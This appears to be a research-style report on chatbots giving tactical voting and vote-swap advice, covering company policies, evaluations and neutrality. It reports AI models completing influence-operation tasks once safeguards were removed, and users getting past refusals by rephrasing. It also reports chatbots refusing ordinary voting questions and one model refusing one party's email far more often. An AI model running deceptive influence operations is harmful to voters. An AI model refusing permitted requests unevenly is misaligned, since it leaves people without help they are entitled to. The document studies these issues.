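Those summaries had disappeared while researchers were studying them. *AI and Elections* (2026), by the American pro-democracy group States United, reports that Google began replacing them with lists of links around 2 February. Spot checks suggested that questions on other subjects still got summaries on the same days.

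In September Google announced election tools for its search summaries, AI Mode and the Gemini app. *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026) describes them as a way to find polling places, registration deadlines and results. It doesn't cover voting advice, tactical or otherwise. Google evidently doesn't block every request for a recommendation, since Gemini ranked candidates in most of ITS Rio's tests in Brazil.

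Google's rules for users, set out in its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), are also fairly permissive and don't ban campaigning. They forbid spam, impersonation, fraud, and misleading claims about "governmental or democratic processes" meant to deceive. The last rule clearly covers a false voting date. It's less clear whether it covers a false claim that Labour can't win in Hendon, which is about the state of a race rather than the process, but Google's general ban on deceptive actions may apply.

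### Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Microsoft has separate rules for businesses and consumers, and neither set bans campaigning. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's *Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct* forbids intentionally deceptive content about election integrity, as well as fake accounts and other inauthentic activity. Business customers also may not simulate a politician's voice or image, even with the politician's consent, so a vote-swapping site couldn't use an AI-generated Jill Stein to greet visitors. For consumers, Microsoft's *Policies* prohibit deceptive AI-generated election content, such as faked recordings of candidates.

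Microsoft's code also covers OpenAI models that businesses use through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. If OpenAI's policy doesn't also bind those businesses, a campaign group could run a tactical voting chatbot on Azure that it couldn't run through OpenAI.

Bernard found that Meta's 2026 election statement has no information about safeguards for the Meta AI chatbot. Meta prohibits using its Llama models to create or promote disinformation, but people can download those models and run them on their own computers, where Meta can't easily see how they're used.

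Grok is made by SpaceXAI, also known as xAI. The company's current *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) has no section on elections. It forbids spam, fake accounts, false endorsements and misleading people about the use of AI. Honest campaigning and voting advice are allowed by default. Bernard cites a report in the San Francisco Standard that Grok will readily endorse candidates. He also notes that Perplexity, a smaller company, prohibits using its search chatbot for political campaigns.

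Applied to the four levels of help, the rules of the companies with published policies on the point come out as follows, wherever local law permits the activity:

| Request | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google, Microsoft and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how a tactical vote or a swap works | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Tell one voter how to stop a candidate | Allowed | Seems allowed | No rule against it |
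| Draft one message to a possible swap partner | Allowed | Seems allowed | No rule against it |
| Run a party-neutral matching service | Allowed if honest and open about using AI | Unclear | No rule against an honest one |
| Run a public chatbot urging tactical votes for named candidates | Allowed if honest and open about being AI | Banned | No rule against an honest one |
| Pair voters with invented swap partners | Banned | Banned | Banned |

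Claude had already advised at least one voter under the 2025 policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a liberal in Los Angeles wanted to keep a Republican out of the mayoral run-off, and Claude told them to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. The old ban on "personalized" targeting makes more sense as a restriction on people who target others than on voters who ask about their own ballots.

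### How well does Claude follow Anthropic's rules?

*An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes tests of whether two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, follow the company's election policy. Anthropic gave them 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. An appropriate response meant refusing a harmful request or helping with a legitimate one. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, or about one mistake in 600 requests.

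Including legitimate requests was sensible, because a model that refused every election-related request would have scored only 50%. But a nearly perfect score suggests that most of the requests were easy to classify.

The models did less well in longer conversations. Anthropic simulated users who tried, over several steps, to set up an influence operation, which is a coordinated attempt to sway opinion through fake identities, fabricated content or similar deception. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. At Opus 4.7's 6% failure rate, someone who tried ten times would have a 46% chance of getting at least one inappropriate response, if each attempt were independent. In real use, monitoring and extra instructions to the model should lower that figure, and a single inappropriate response does not amount to a working influence operation.

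Anthropic also tested for the first time whether its models could plan and run such an operation from start to finish without human prompting. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half the tasks, though Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. An honest tactical voting campaign would use many of the same abilities, since it also has to plan messages, contact people and keep track of replies. Because the work can look much the same, the refusals depend on the model recognising deception.

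Anthropic describes no test of tactical voting or vote swapping, so the scores can't show whether Claude would help a voter find a swap partner or refuse because the request resembles vote buying. They also don't show whether Claude would notice that an organiser's "volunteers" were invented, or correctly identify the candidate in second place.

Anthropic also tested how often its models search the web when asked about the midterms. Opus 4.7 searched in response to 92% of more than 600 questions, and Sonnet 4.6 in response to 95%. The questions covered polling and key races, which a tactical voter needs to know about. Searching makes an outdated answer less likely, but the test did not measure whether the models' answers were accurate.

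The compliance scores also predate the current policy. In April, Anthropic still banned targeting voters by their personal profiles, so a request to decide which Green supporters should get which appeal would have counted as harmful. If Claude still refuses such requests, it is now stricter than the policy. OpenAI's election statement describes monitoring and investigations but gives no comparable scores for how often ChatGPT refuses to mass-produce campaign messages.

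## How do chatbots answer requests for tactical voting advice?

In July 2026 The New York Times interviewed Americans who had used chatbots to fill in their primary ballots, in an article that also ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *‘Who should I vote for?’*. One was Mia Taylor, a liberal in Los Angeles. She photographed her ballot and asked Claude, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude declined to say. When she then asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options, Claude linked to voter guides, described each race, and told her that to help stop the Republican, Spencer Pratt, she should vote for Karen Bass rather than Nithya Raman, a member of the City Council. Pratt was eliminated, and Bass and Raman advanced to the general election.

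Robert Siebelink, a Democrat in Corona, California, narrowed the field of 61 candidates for governor to two Democrats, Xavier Becerra and Tom Steyer. He asked Claude how to strategise, then picked Becerra. His whole ballot took less than half an hour. In Atlanta, Chris Johnson asked ChatGPT which candidate was the most libertarian. It resisted answering until he told it to go by their voting history, then suggested Brad Raffensperger. Rikki Powers of Baltimore asked Claude only for bullet points on each candidate. He said he would never tell an AI how he had voted, so an AI service that matches vote swappers would not suit him.

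Taylor and Johnson both got past a refusal by telling the chatbot what they wanted their vote to achieve. They were then asking for conditional advice, which is easier for a company to defend. But these examples come from a handful of satisfied users whom a reporter found, and none of them could easily tell whether the tactical part of the answer was right.

### How many people ask?

Few people ask chatbots for voting advice yet. A Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in October 2026 found that 8% were using chatbots for information about the midterms (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Of those, 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, which is about 3% of all adults, or roughly eight million people.

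Broader questions produce higher figures. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots in 2024 to look for information relevant to their choice. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, de León, Votta and colleagues asked 1,220 people how likely they were to consult an AI tool about candidates, parties or election issues. One in ten said they were likely to, as did 17% of those under 35. However, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) found that 63% of American adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them pick a candidate.

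None of these figures separates tactical questions from other kinds. But if one in a hundred of those eight million Americans had a tactical question, that would be 80,000 people, more than any vote-swapping site has signed up.

### What good tactical advice needs

A tactical vote makes a difference only if it makes or breaks a tie, so an adviser has to work out which ties are likely. That takes five things:

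- the voting rule, including any run-off or minimum share for winning seats
- the candidates who are actually standing in the user's district
- recent evidence of how much support each has there
- an idea of how wrong that evidence could be
- the user's ranking of the possible results, not just the name of the candidate they want to stop

Taylor's case shows why an adviser needs to consider the voting rule first. In an ordinary plurality election, the best way to stop Pratt would have been to vote for his strongest opponent. But Los Angeles was choosing two candidates to advance to November, so keeping Pratt out meant getting both Bass and Raman ahead of him. The useful vote for that purpose was for whichever of them was in more danger of coming third, so Claude's answer was right only if that was Bass. If Taylor mainly wanted to be sure that Pratt never became mayor, she might instead have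 wanted to vote for the candidate more likely to beat him in November, which could also justify Claude's answer. That is a different aim, and a good adviser would have asked which she meant.

The user's full ranking matters most when the race is close. If two candidates are equally likely to beat the one she wants to stop, she has no tactical reason to abandon the one she prefers, and "vote for your favourite" is the best tactical advice.

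### How old data can reverse the advice

Gorton and Denton, a constituency in Manchester, held a by-election on 26 February 2026. Many voters there wanted to stop Reform UK, Nigel Farage's party, and had to choose between Labour, which held the seat, and the Greens. The right advice depended on how recent the evidence was:

| Evidence | Green | Labour | Reform | Best vote to stop Reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
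| 2024 general election result | 13.2% | 50.8% | 14.1% | Labour |
| 2024 result adjusted for later polls | About 20% | About 36% | – | Labour |
| Poll two days before, likely voters | 30% | 28% | 28% | Nearly a toss-up, leaning Green |
| By-election result | 40.6% | 25.4% | 28.7% | Green |

The first and last rows come from UK Parliament's *By-election for the constituency of Gorton and Denton on 26 February 2026* (2026). Opinium carried out the poll for Byline Times and a group called Forward Democracy.

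A chatbot that relied on the 2024 result would have told people to vote Labour, and so would one that adjusted it for later changes in the polls. According to the tactical voting site tactical.vote, Labour had fallen 15 points in the polls since 2024 and the Greens had risen seven. Applying those changes to the local result, as in the second row, still leaves Labour far ahead of the Greens.

The site recommended the Greens anyway. According to The London Economic, it explained that its rules would normally have led it to recommend Labour, but that governments tend to do badly in by-elections and Labour-leaning voters were more willing to switch to the Greens than the other way round. The Movement Forward also chose the Greens. Both sites were right, and reaching that recommendation required knowledge of how by-elections work as well as up-to-date numbers.

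Even the final poll was a poor guide to the result. It put the Greens two points ahead of Reform among likely voters, and they won by 12. Tactical voters may have switched to the Greens at the last moment, perhaps partly because the tactical voting sites had told them to. Based on the poll alone, an honest adviser would have said that either of Reform's two main rivals might beat it, and asked the user which she preferred.

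Bad advice would probably have done little harm here. Labour and the Greens won 24,344 votes between them, and Reform won 10,578. If Labour and the Greens had split their votes equally, each would have had 12,172, so one of them would have beaten Reform however many voters a chatbot had moved between them. Nobody could have counted on that beforehand, because an even split in the poll would have put both parties just one point ahead of Reform.

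### Matching voters to parties

Researchers have mostly tested how well chatbots match voters to parties, rather than how well they give tactical advice. They give a chatbot a voter's opinions, ask which party the voter should support, and compare the answer with the party that fits best. Matching matters for tactical voting because it is hard for voters to rank the possible results without knowing which parties they agree with.

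Before the 2025 election, the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. Its *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, and that one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the shares as 30% for the far-right PVV and 25% for the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. According to de León and colleagues, several parties hardly ever appeared, even for voters whose views matched theirs perfectly. D66, which the chatbots rarely suggested, went on to win the most votes.

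Steering people towards large parties can be good tactical advice under plurality voting, but it rarely is in the Netherlands, where a party needs only about 0.7% of the national vote to win a seat.

A Danish team found a similar problem when it built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to an online quiz. Some models never suggested the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or Venstre, one of the country's traditional governing parties, as a first choice. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased...* (2026) says that the models recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. The researchers gave the models no background information and tested only what they had learned in training, so a chatbot that searches the web might do better.

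The most favourable result comes from Germany. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election. Each voter had placed themselves on an 11-point scale for taxes and spending, immigration, and climate policy, and had rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. As a benchmark, the researchers used experts' estimates of the parties' positions. They multiplied the gap between voter and party on each issue by the voter's importance rating, then picked the party with the smallest total. For example, a voter at 9 on immigration who rated the issue 5 would score 15 on that issue against a party at 6.

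Gemini chose the same party as the benchmark for just under 70% of voters. If voters had followed its advice, slightly more than half would have chosen a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and about 12% would have chosen one further away. People with little interest in politics would have gained the most. When Gemini got it wrong, it usually picked a party on the same side of politics as the benchmark's choice. It recommended the far-right AfD too often, to 29% of voters compared with about 19% for the benchmark, and hardly ever suggested two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW.

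The benchmark is an easy test because it describes voters by their positions on three issues, given on numerical scales, and real users don't describe themselves that way. It also leaves out whether a party can win seats. The liberal FDP fell below Germany's 5% threshold in 2025, so votes for it won no seats, even when it matched a voter's opinions perfectly.

### A tactical failure in Hungary

Thresholds mattered even more in Hungary, where the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin campaign group, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini in March 2026 for *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026). The researchers wrote five profiles, each of which copied one party's positions exactly. They gave every profile to both chatbots ten times with the question "Who should I vote for?" and ten times with a request for percentage matches, for a total of 200 answers.

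The preliminary results cover two of the profiles, one for the governing party, Fidesz, and the other for its main challenger, Tisza. These are the answers to the question about whom to vote for:

| Result | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Fidesz profile: picked out Fidesz | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tisza profile: picked out Tisza | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Tisza profile: mentioned Tisza at all | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
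| Tisza profile: discussed parties that weren't running | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

In half of the Tisza runs, ChatGPT named the Democratic Coalition (DK) as the closest match. DK had no significant chance of reaching the 5% it needed for seats from the national list. A voter who wanted to remove Fidesz and followed that answer would have moved their vote from the only party that could do it to one that was unlikely to win any seats. Tisza won a two-thirds majority, so the mistake didn't matter.

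The most likely cause is outdated information. Tisza became a serious force only in 2024, so a model that relied on its training data would have much more information about the opposition that Tisza had replaced. ChatGPT also mentioned Momentum, an older opposition party that had decided not to run.

The match percentages were no more reliable. One ChatGPT answer gave a Fidesz-like voter a 25–35% match with the Socialists, and another gave the same voter 60–70%. Both chatbots often began by warning that they couldn't tell people how to vote or calculate an exact match, but then gave detailed guidance.

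Liberties later published findings on all five parties. Simon writes in *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* that the answers gave "almost no attention to strategic voting", local contests or possible coalitions. That is a weakness, because a Hungarian voter who lists her opinions and asks whom to support would probably want to know that the suggested party may get no seats. But the question didn't mention tactics, so the test found only that chatbots seldom volunteer tactical information. They may still give it when someone like Taylor asks.

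### Do chatbots know who is standing?

BBC Wales tested six chatbots with three fictional voters in the week of the Welsh parliamentary election in May 2026. Summer's *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election* reported that some at first refused to say whom to vote for, but after follow-up questions all six recommended one or two parties to at least one of the voters. The chatbots mostly agreed about two of the voters. For the third, a lorry driver worried about the cost of living and the health service, ChatGPT suggested Labour or Plaid Cymru and Grok suggested Reform UK, though these details were too few to support more than a guess.

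All six chatbots correctly described the election's new proportional system, which is encouraging because the system changed the purpose of a tactical vote. Each constituency now elects six members, so tactical voters have to think about which parties are competing for the last seat instead of who will come first.

The chatbots were worse on local facts. Copilot put a town in the wrong constituency. ChatGPT and Meta AI named candidates who weren't on the actual lists. Gemini's list of who might "usually" stand in one constituency included a politician who had died in 2025. Any of these mistakes could ruin tactical advice, even if the reasoning that followed was good.

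American tests have found fewer outright errors but many omissions. States United found verifiable mistakes in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers to voters' questions in autumn 2025 and in none a few months later. But when asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time. For Arizona, where the field was large and still changing, every written answer from ChatGPT or Google was incomplete. A missing candidate could be a spoiler, a minor candidate who takes votes from one side.

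Web search doesn't solve this. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six models with web search on questions about voting rules in ten American states. It rated 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones as accurate and complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best in English, at 89%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64%, despite its high search rate in Anthropic's own test. Most of the poor answers were incomplete rather than wrong, and the researchers chose states with recent or disputed changes to their rules. Even so, 20% of the English answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro were out of date, and Meta's Muse Spark got the election date wrong twice.

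People may still be better off asking a chatbot than not. The AI Security Institute ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine, and both groups learned about the same amount. Those issues included immigration and climate change, on which there is plenty of good material, whereas information about the race in one constituency may come from a single poll.

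### Party propaganda in the search results

A chatbot that searches the web can also pick up material that a party wrote to win votes. The political economists Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki found a case of this in Japan, according to Shorenstein APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor*. In the last week before the February 2026 general election, they gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search, and asked which party each voter should support.

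When the profiles contained left-leaning policy views, all five models overwhelmingly chose the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties held broadly similar positions. The choice didn't reflect a general bias to the left, because three of the five models often recommended the conservative Liberal Democratic Party when the profiles contained no policy views.

Hall and Miyazaki traced the pattern to the sources the models cited. The Communist Party publishes its daily newspaper, Akahata, on a website that anyone can read. Japan's big news organisations block AI companies' software from their sites, mainly over copyright. The models found plenty of Akahata articles, treated them as ordinary journalism, and relied on them. The advice was also tactically poor for many left-wing voters, because the Communists rarely win the single-member districts that fill most lower house seats.

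Readers of Akahata can at least tell who publishes it, but on the eve of the Gorton and Denton by-election, voters received a leaflet from "Tactical Choice", an organisation that doesn't seem to exist, according to JOE's *Greens accuse Labour of inventing 'fictitious' tactical voting group* (Herbert, 2026). The leaflet recommended Labour, citing a new prediction from the previous 24 hours. The Greens accused Labour of inventing the group. A Labour spokesman didn't deny it, and replied that the Greens had been "pumping out fake news" for weeks. The article came out on polling day, too late for many voters to hear of the row.

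Labour also shared a bar chart based on the Opinium poll that showed it one point ahead of Reform. Full Fact's *Labour by-election bar chart fails to show poll put them level* noted that the chart omitted the Greens, who had the same share as Labour. Other parties' leaflets drew complaints too. The New World's *Rats in a sack* quotes Professor Ford, who complained to the returning officer that the Greens had twice used his picture and misrepresented his words.

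Nobody appears to have checked whether a chatbot repeated any of this. But the leaflet claimed to have the newest data, which a sensible adviser looks for. A chatbot that simply preferred the most recent source would have trusted "Tactical Choice" over the two genuine sites, which had made their recommendations a week earlier. To avoid that, it would have to check who was behind the prediction and whether a poll supported it.

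Campaign strategists have begun looking for ways to get more favourable answers from chatbots, according to The New York Times, by publishing more material online in formats that chatbots tend to draw on, such as bullet points. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the newspaper that chatbots should ideally use a verified database instead of the whole internet. Some evidence suggests this works. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 voters in California and Texas. Those who used an AI guide built on data from Ballotpedia, a non-partisan encyclopedia of elections, chose candidates who fitted their policy views better than voters who used their usual sources did. A similar guide for tactical voters would also need reliable polling for each district, which often doesn't exist.

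### No test of vote swapping

None of these tests included a request to explain a vote swap, find a swap partner or say whether swapping was legal. None included a question about how to stop a named candidate in a named district, with the answer checked against the polls. The closest evidence is Taylor's conversation with Claude, but one conversation can't show how often chatbots give correct tactical advice.

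Testing this would be fairly cheap. Before a British election, researchers could ask each chatbot how to vote to stop a given party in each of 100 marginal constituencies, repeating every question ten times. They could compare the answers with the latest constituency estimates and, after the election, with the results. They could include places like Gorton and Denton, where the last election result suggests voting for the wrong party, and check whether the answers mention when a race is too close to call.

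Researchers could ask the same question about vote swapping for voters in California, Pennsylvania and Ontario, where the law differs. A chatbot that confuses swapping with vote buying would wrongly refuse all three requests. One that relies only on *Porter v. Bowen* might wrongly tell the Pennsylvania voter that a court has settled the matter.

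## Can an assistant help with tactics and stay politically neutral?

Correct tactical advice can change who wins, which seems to conflict with AI companies' promises of political neutrality. Whether it does depends on what neutrality means. There are three common meanings:

- **No effect:** the assistant doesn't change the result.
- **No preference:** the assistant doesn't say or hint who ought to win.
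- **Equal help (even-handedness):** users with opposing views get help of the same quality.

An assistant can meet one of these standards and fail another. It could tell everyone it hoped Labour would win, yet help Conservatives with their tactics as well as it helped anyone else. It could also keep its opinions to itself but still be biased, if it answered only left-wing users' tactical questions.

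### Refusing affects results too

An assistant that many voters use may affect the result whether it helps or refuses. Suppose C's six supporters in the 21-voter example ask an assistant how to stop A and have no other way to find out. B wins if the assistant answers correctly, and A wins if it refuses.

Refusing to help may affect the election, though a company could argue that it leaves the election as it would have been without AI. Someone who asks a chatbot may be doing so instead of looking up a poll, and may not look further after a refusal. Refusals also matter less to people who follow politics closely, since they already know who is in second place.

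Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that people were much more likely to ask Claude for help with a decision in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Voters who know little about a race often choose a familiar name or the first one on the ballot paper, so refusing to help them tends to benefit incumbents and candidates listed first. Refusing is therefore not neutral, though a company may be less to blame for it than for giving bad advice.

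The effect is probably small for now. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American Claude conversations during a week before the election.

The philosopher John Rawls abandoned neutrality of effect as a standard for governments in *Political Liberalism* (1993), because any constitution helps some ways of life flourish more than others. Jillian Fisher and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025), arguing that training data, algorithms and conversations with users all introduce bias, and that people disagree about what would count as neutral. They recommended approximating neutrality and described eight ways to do it, including refusing to answer, presenting several reasonable views, and offering the public a range of models with different leanings.

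Whether an assistant expresses a political preference is partly a matter of perception. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to 30 political questions. Both Democrats and Republicans thought most of the models leaned left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant. But this instruction might not remove bias that comes from the sources a model finds online, such as the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper.

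Tactical questions are easier to answer neutrally than most of the questions in these studies. Whether taxes should rise depends on people's values, but which candidate is second in Cheltenham is a factual question, even though the evidence on it may be poor.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

Claude's constitution is Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. In April 2026 Anthropic summarised the political part as treating different viewpoints "with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". It wants Claude's answers to help people reach their own conclusions rather than steer them. Together, these aims include giving equal help and much of what it takes to express no preference.

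The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who all serve people across political divides. By default, Claude shouldn't volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Anthropic also warns against false balance, so Claude shouldn't tell supporters of a party in a distant fourth place that their party has a chance.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised around five values on 29 October 2026. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be "objective by default, with the user in control" on politics, and not to nudge anyone by hiding relevant facts or viewpoints.

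In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a new passage in which OpenAI warns that a model substitutes its own judgment for the user's when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants." The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret.

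The previous version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also set red lines, which ruled out using the company's models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. Mowshowitz compared it with the current version and found the red lines unchanged. Honest tactical advice doesn't cross them, and it may even increase participation by giving people whose favourite can't win a reason to vote.

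### Is conditional advice neutral?

"If you want to stop A, vote for B" is a claim about the state of the race, and it is true or false regardless of who reads it. A's campaign manager could use the same information to decide which rival to attack. An assistant can give this advice and still follow both companies' principles, as long as it would do the same for someone who wanted to stop B.

Tactical advice stops being neutral if the assistant guesses the voter's aim. In the new Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to use context, including memories of earlier conversations, to work out what people want. Suppose ChatGPT remembers that a woman in Cheltenham admires trade unions, and she asks how to vote tactically. If it simply answers "Liberal Democrat", it has assumed that she wants to stop the Conservative. The guess is reasonable, but it is the kind of private decision OpenAI warns about.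 ChatGPT should ask her which result she most wants to avoid.

It is harder to decide when an assistant should bring up tactics without being asked. Suppose a voter asks which party best fits her views, and the answer is the Greens, who are a distant third in her constituency. She would probably want to know that they are third, but telling her may push her towards a bigger party.

OpenAI's treatment of the angry email suggests that the assistant should mention the Greens' local position in a sentence and leave the decision to her. It would have to do the same for a Reform UK supporter whose party was equally far behind. It could tell her that the Greens are "third in the latest poll", but calling a Green vote "a wasted vote" would put pressure on her. A worked example like this would be useful in the Model Spec, since Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers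 and teach little about difficult cases.

### Equal help can have unequal effects

Suppose an assistant always names the candidate with the best chance of beating the one the user wants to stop. In the two invented constituencies below, half of the third party's supporters ask for advice and follow it.

| Constituency | Conservative | Labour | Green | Reform UK | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
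| Northfield, no advice | 42% | 36% | 14% | – | Conservative |
| Northfield, with advice | 42% | 43% | 7% | – | Labour |
| Southfield, no advice | 36% | 42% | – | 14% | Labour |
| Southfield, with advice | 43% | 42% | – | 7% | Conservative |

The rule helps left-wing voters in Northfield and right-wing voters in Southfield, and the two main parties still win one seat each.

But a real country may have 60 constituencies like Northfield and 20 like Southfield. The same advice would then move 60 seats to the left and 20 to the right. Tactical advice helps a bloc only when its voters are split between candidates and need to coordinate. A Conservative could fairly complain that a company that knows about this imbalance and still offers the advice is helping Labour, even if its assistant treats Conservatives politely.

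The complaint is right about the effect, but the imbalance comes from how the parties and their supporters are spread across the country, and a published poll produces the same imbalance. To cancel it out, the assistant would have to refuse to help voters in 40 of the 60 Northfields while helping those in all 20 Southfields. That would give people worse help because of their politics, and someone at the company would have to decide how many seats each side should win. Refusing everyone would leave the united bloc with its advantage.

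Which side is divided also changes over time. In Canada's 1997 election the Liberals won a majority of seats with 38% of the vote, while two right-wing parties, Reform and the Progressive Conservatives, took about 19% each. In 2011 the Conservatives won a majority with 40%, while three parties to their left shared 53%. Not all voters on the divided side would have switched, but the same tactical advice would mostly have helped the right in 1997 and the left in 2011. A company is being even-handed if it would keep the same rule whichever side was divided, but not if it offers tactical advice only when that helps its favourite party.

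Small parties have a better case, because the effect on them doesn't even out in the same way. The Greens lose half their votes in Northfield, and Reform loses half its votes in Southfield. A low vote also makes a party look hopeless at the next election, and in the United States it can cost the party federal funding.

Accurate advice limits the damage that tactical voting does to small parties. The assistant should tell a Green supporter in a safe constituency that she can vote Green without affecting who wins. Most American voters live in safe states and should get the same answer about the presidential election. Up-to-date advice can also help a small party that is gaining support, as the Greens were in Gorton and Denton. A vote swap can replace the vote that a small party loses when a supporter votes tactically.

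Small parties will still lose some votes to tactical voting in marginal constituencies. That is a drawback, but these voters have decided that stopping a candidate matters more to them than supporting their favourite. An assistant that hid the state of the race to protect small parties would be steering these voters' choices.

### How companies measure even-handedness

Anthropic tests a model's even-handedness by giving it the same task from opposing political sides, such as arguing for the Democratic and the Republican position on health care. Another model then grades whether the two answers are equally good. A model that defends one position at length and the other in a single sentence would score poorly. The test Anthropic published in November 2025 had 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics.

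Roytburg (2025) reported the first comparison between companies in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*. The October 2026 scores come from The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on a website run largely by AI models.

| Date | Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|---|
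| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

If the test stayed the same, the share of unequal pairs for the Sonnet models fell from 6% to 1% in a year. But Anthropic designed the test and ran it on its own models, and The Stochastic Parrot couldn't find how many pairs the 99% was based on, or who or what graded them.

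The website also ran 36 pairs of its own. Two graders from other companies judged Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 35 or 36 of them and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. With so few pairs, the true rates could be as low as 82%.

One of its prompts asks for an email to a neighbour on behalf of one party, which is close to what a vote swapper might ask for. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write the Republican version in seven of ten attempts and the Democratic version in one of ten. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50, but this result comes from a single prompt, and other wordings might give a different result.

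OpenAI uses a different method, described in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025). The evaluation uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written with varying political slants, and measures five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing the model's own opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Amplifying the user's view is an obvious risk with tactical questions. If someone asks how to stop "that crook", the assistant should name the strongest opponent without agreeing that the candidate is a crook.

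OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than its earlier models, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias. The 0.01% figure covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, most of which isn't political, so it can't be compared with Anthropic's scores. OpenAI mentioned the evaluation in its October 2026 election statement but gave no newer figure.

### A paired test for tactical requests

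None of these published scores measures tactical advice. A test could pair "help me stop candidate A" with "help me stop candidate B", but asking both questions about the same district isn't enough. If A is in first place and B in second, a voter who wants to stop B only needs to know who is winning, while one who wants to stop A needs to know which challenger is strongest. An assistant could therefore be better at answering the question about stopping B without being biased.

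Researchers could solve this problem by using invented districts. They could put Northfield's poll figures in the prompt and ask how to stop the Conservative. Then they could swap the party names, so that Labour leads a divided right, and ask how to stop Labour. Only the names change, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from them. Researchers could then use real districts, matched for how close the race is and how much polling exists, to check whether the assistant finds equally good evidence for both sides.

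For each answer, the researchers should record whether the assistant:

- named the right candidate, or correctly called the race safe or too close to call
- refused, or answered only after the user asked again
- added an opinion or a lecture that the user hadn't asked for
- stated what the vote would cost the user's favourite party

A grader that looks only at tone would miss differences in how much two answers help. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 was used to check the company's own grading, it sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do the task. In a test of tactical voting advice, one voter might learn that Labour is second while the other gets polite advice to compare the candidates' policies. The researchers should also report accuracy separately, because an assistant that refused everyone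 would score perfectly on equality.

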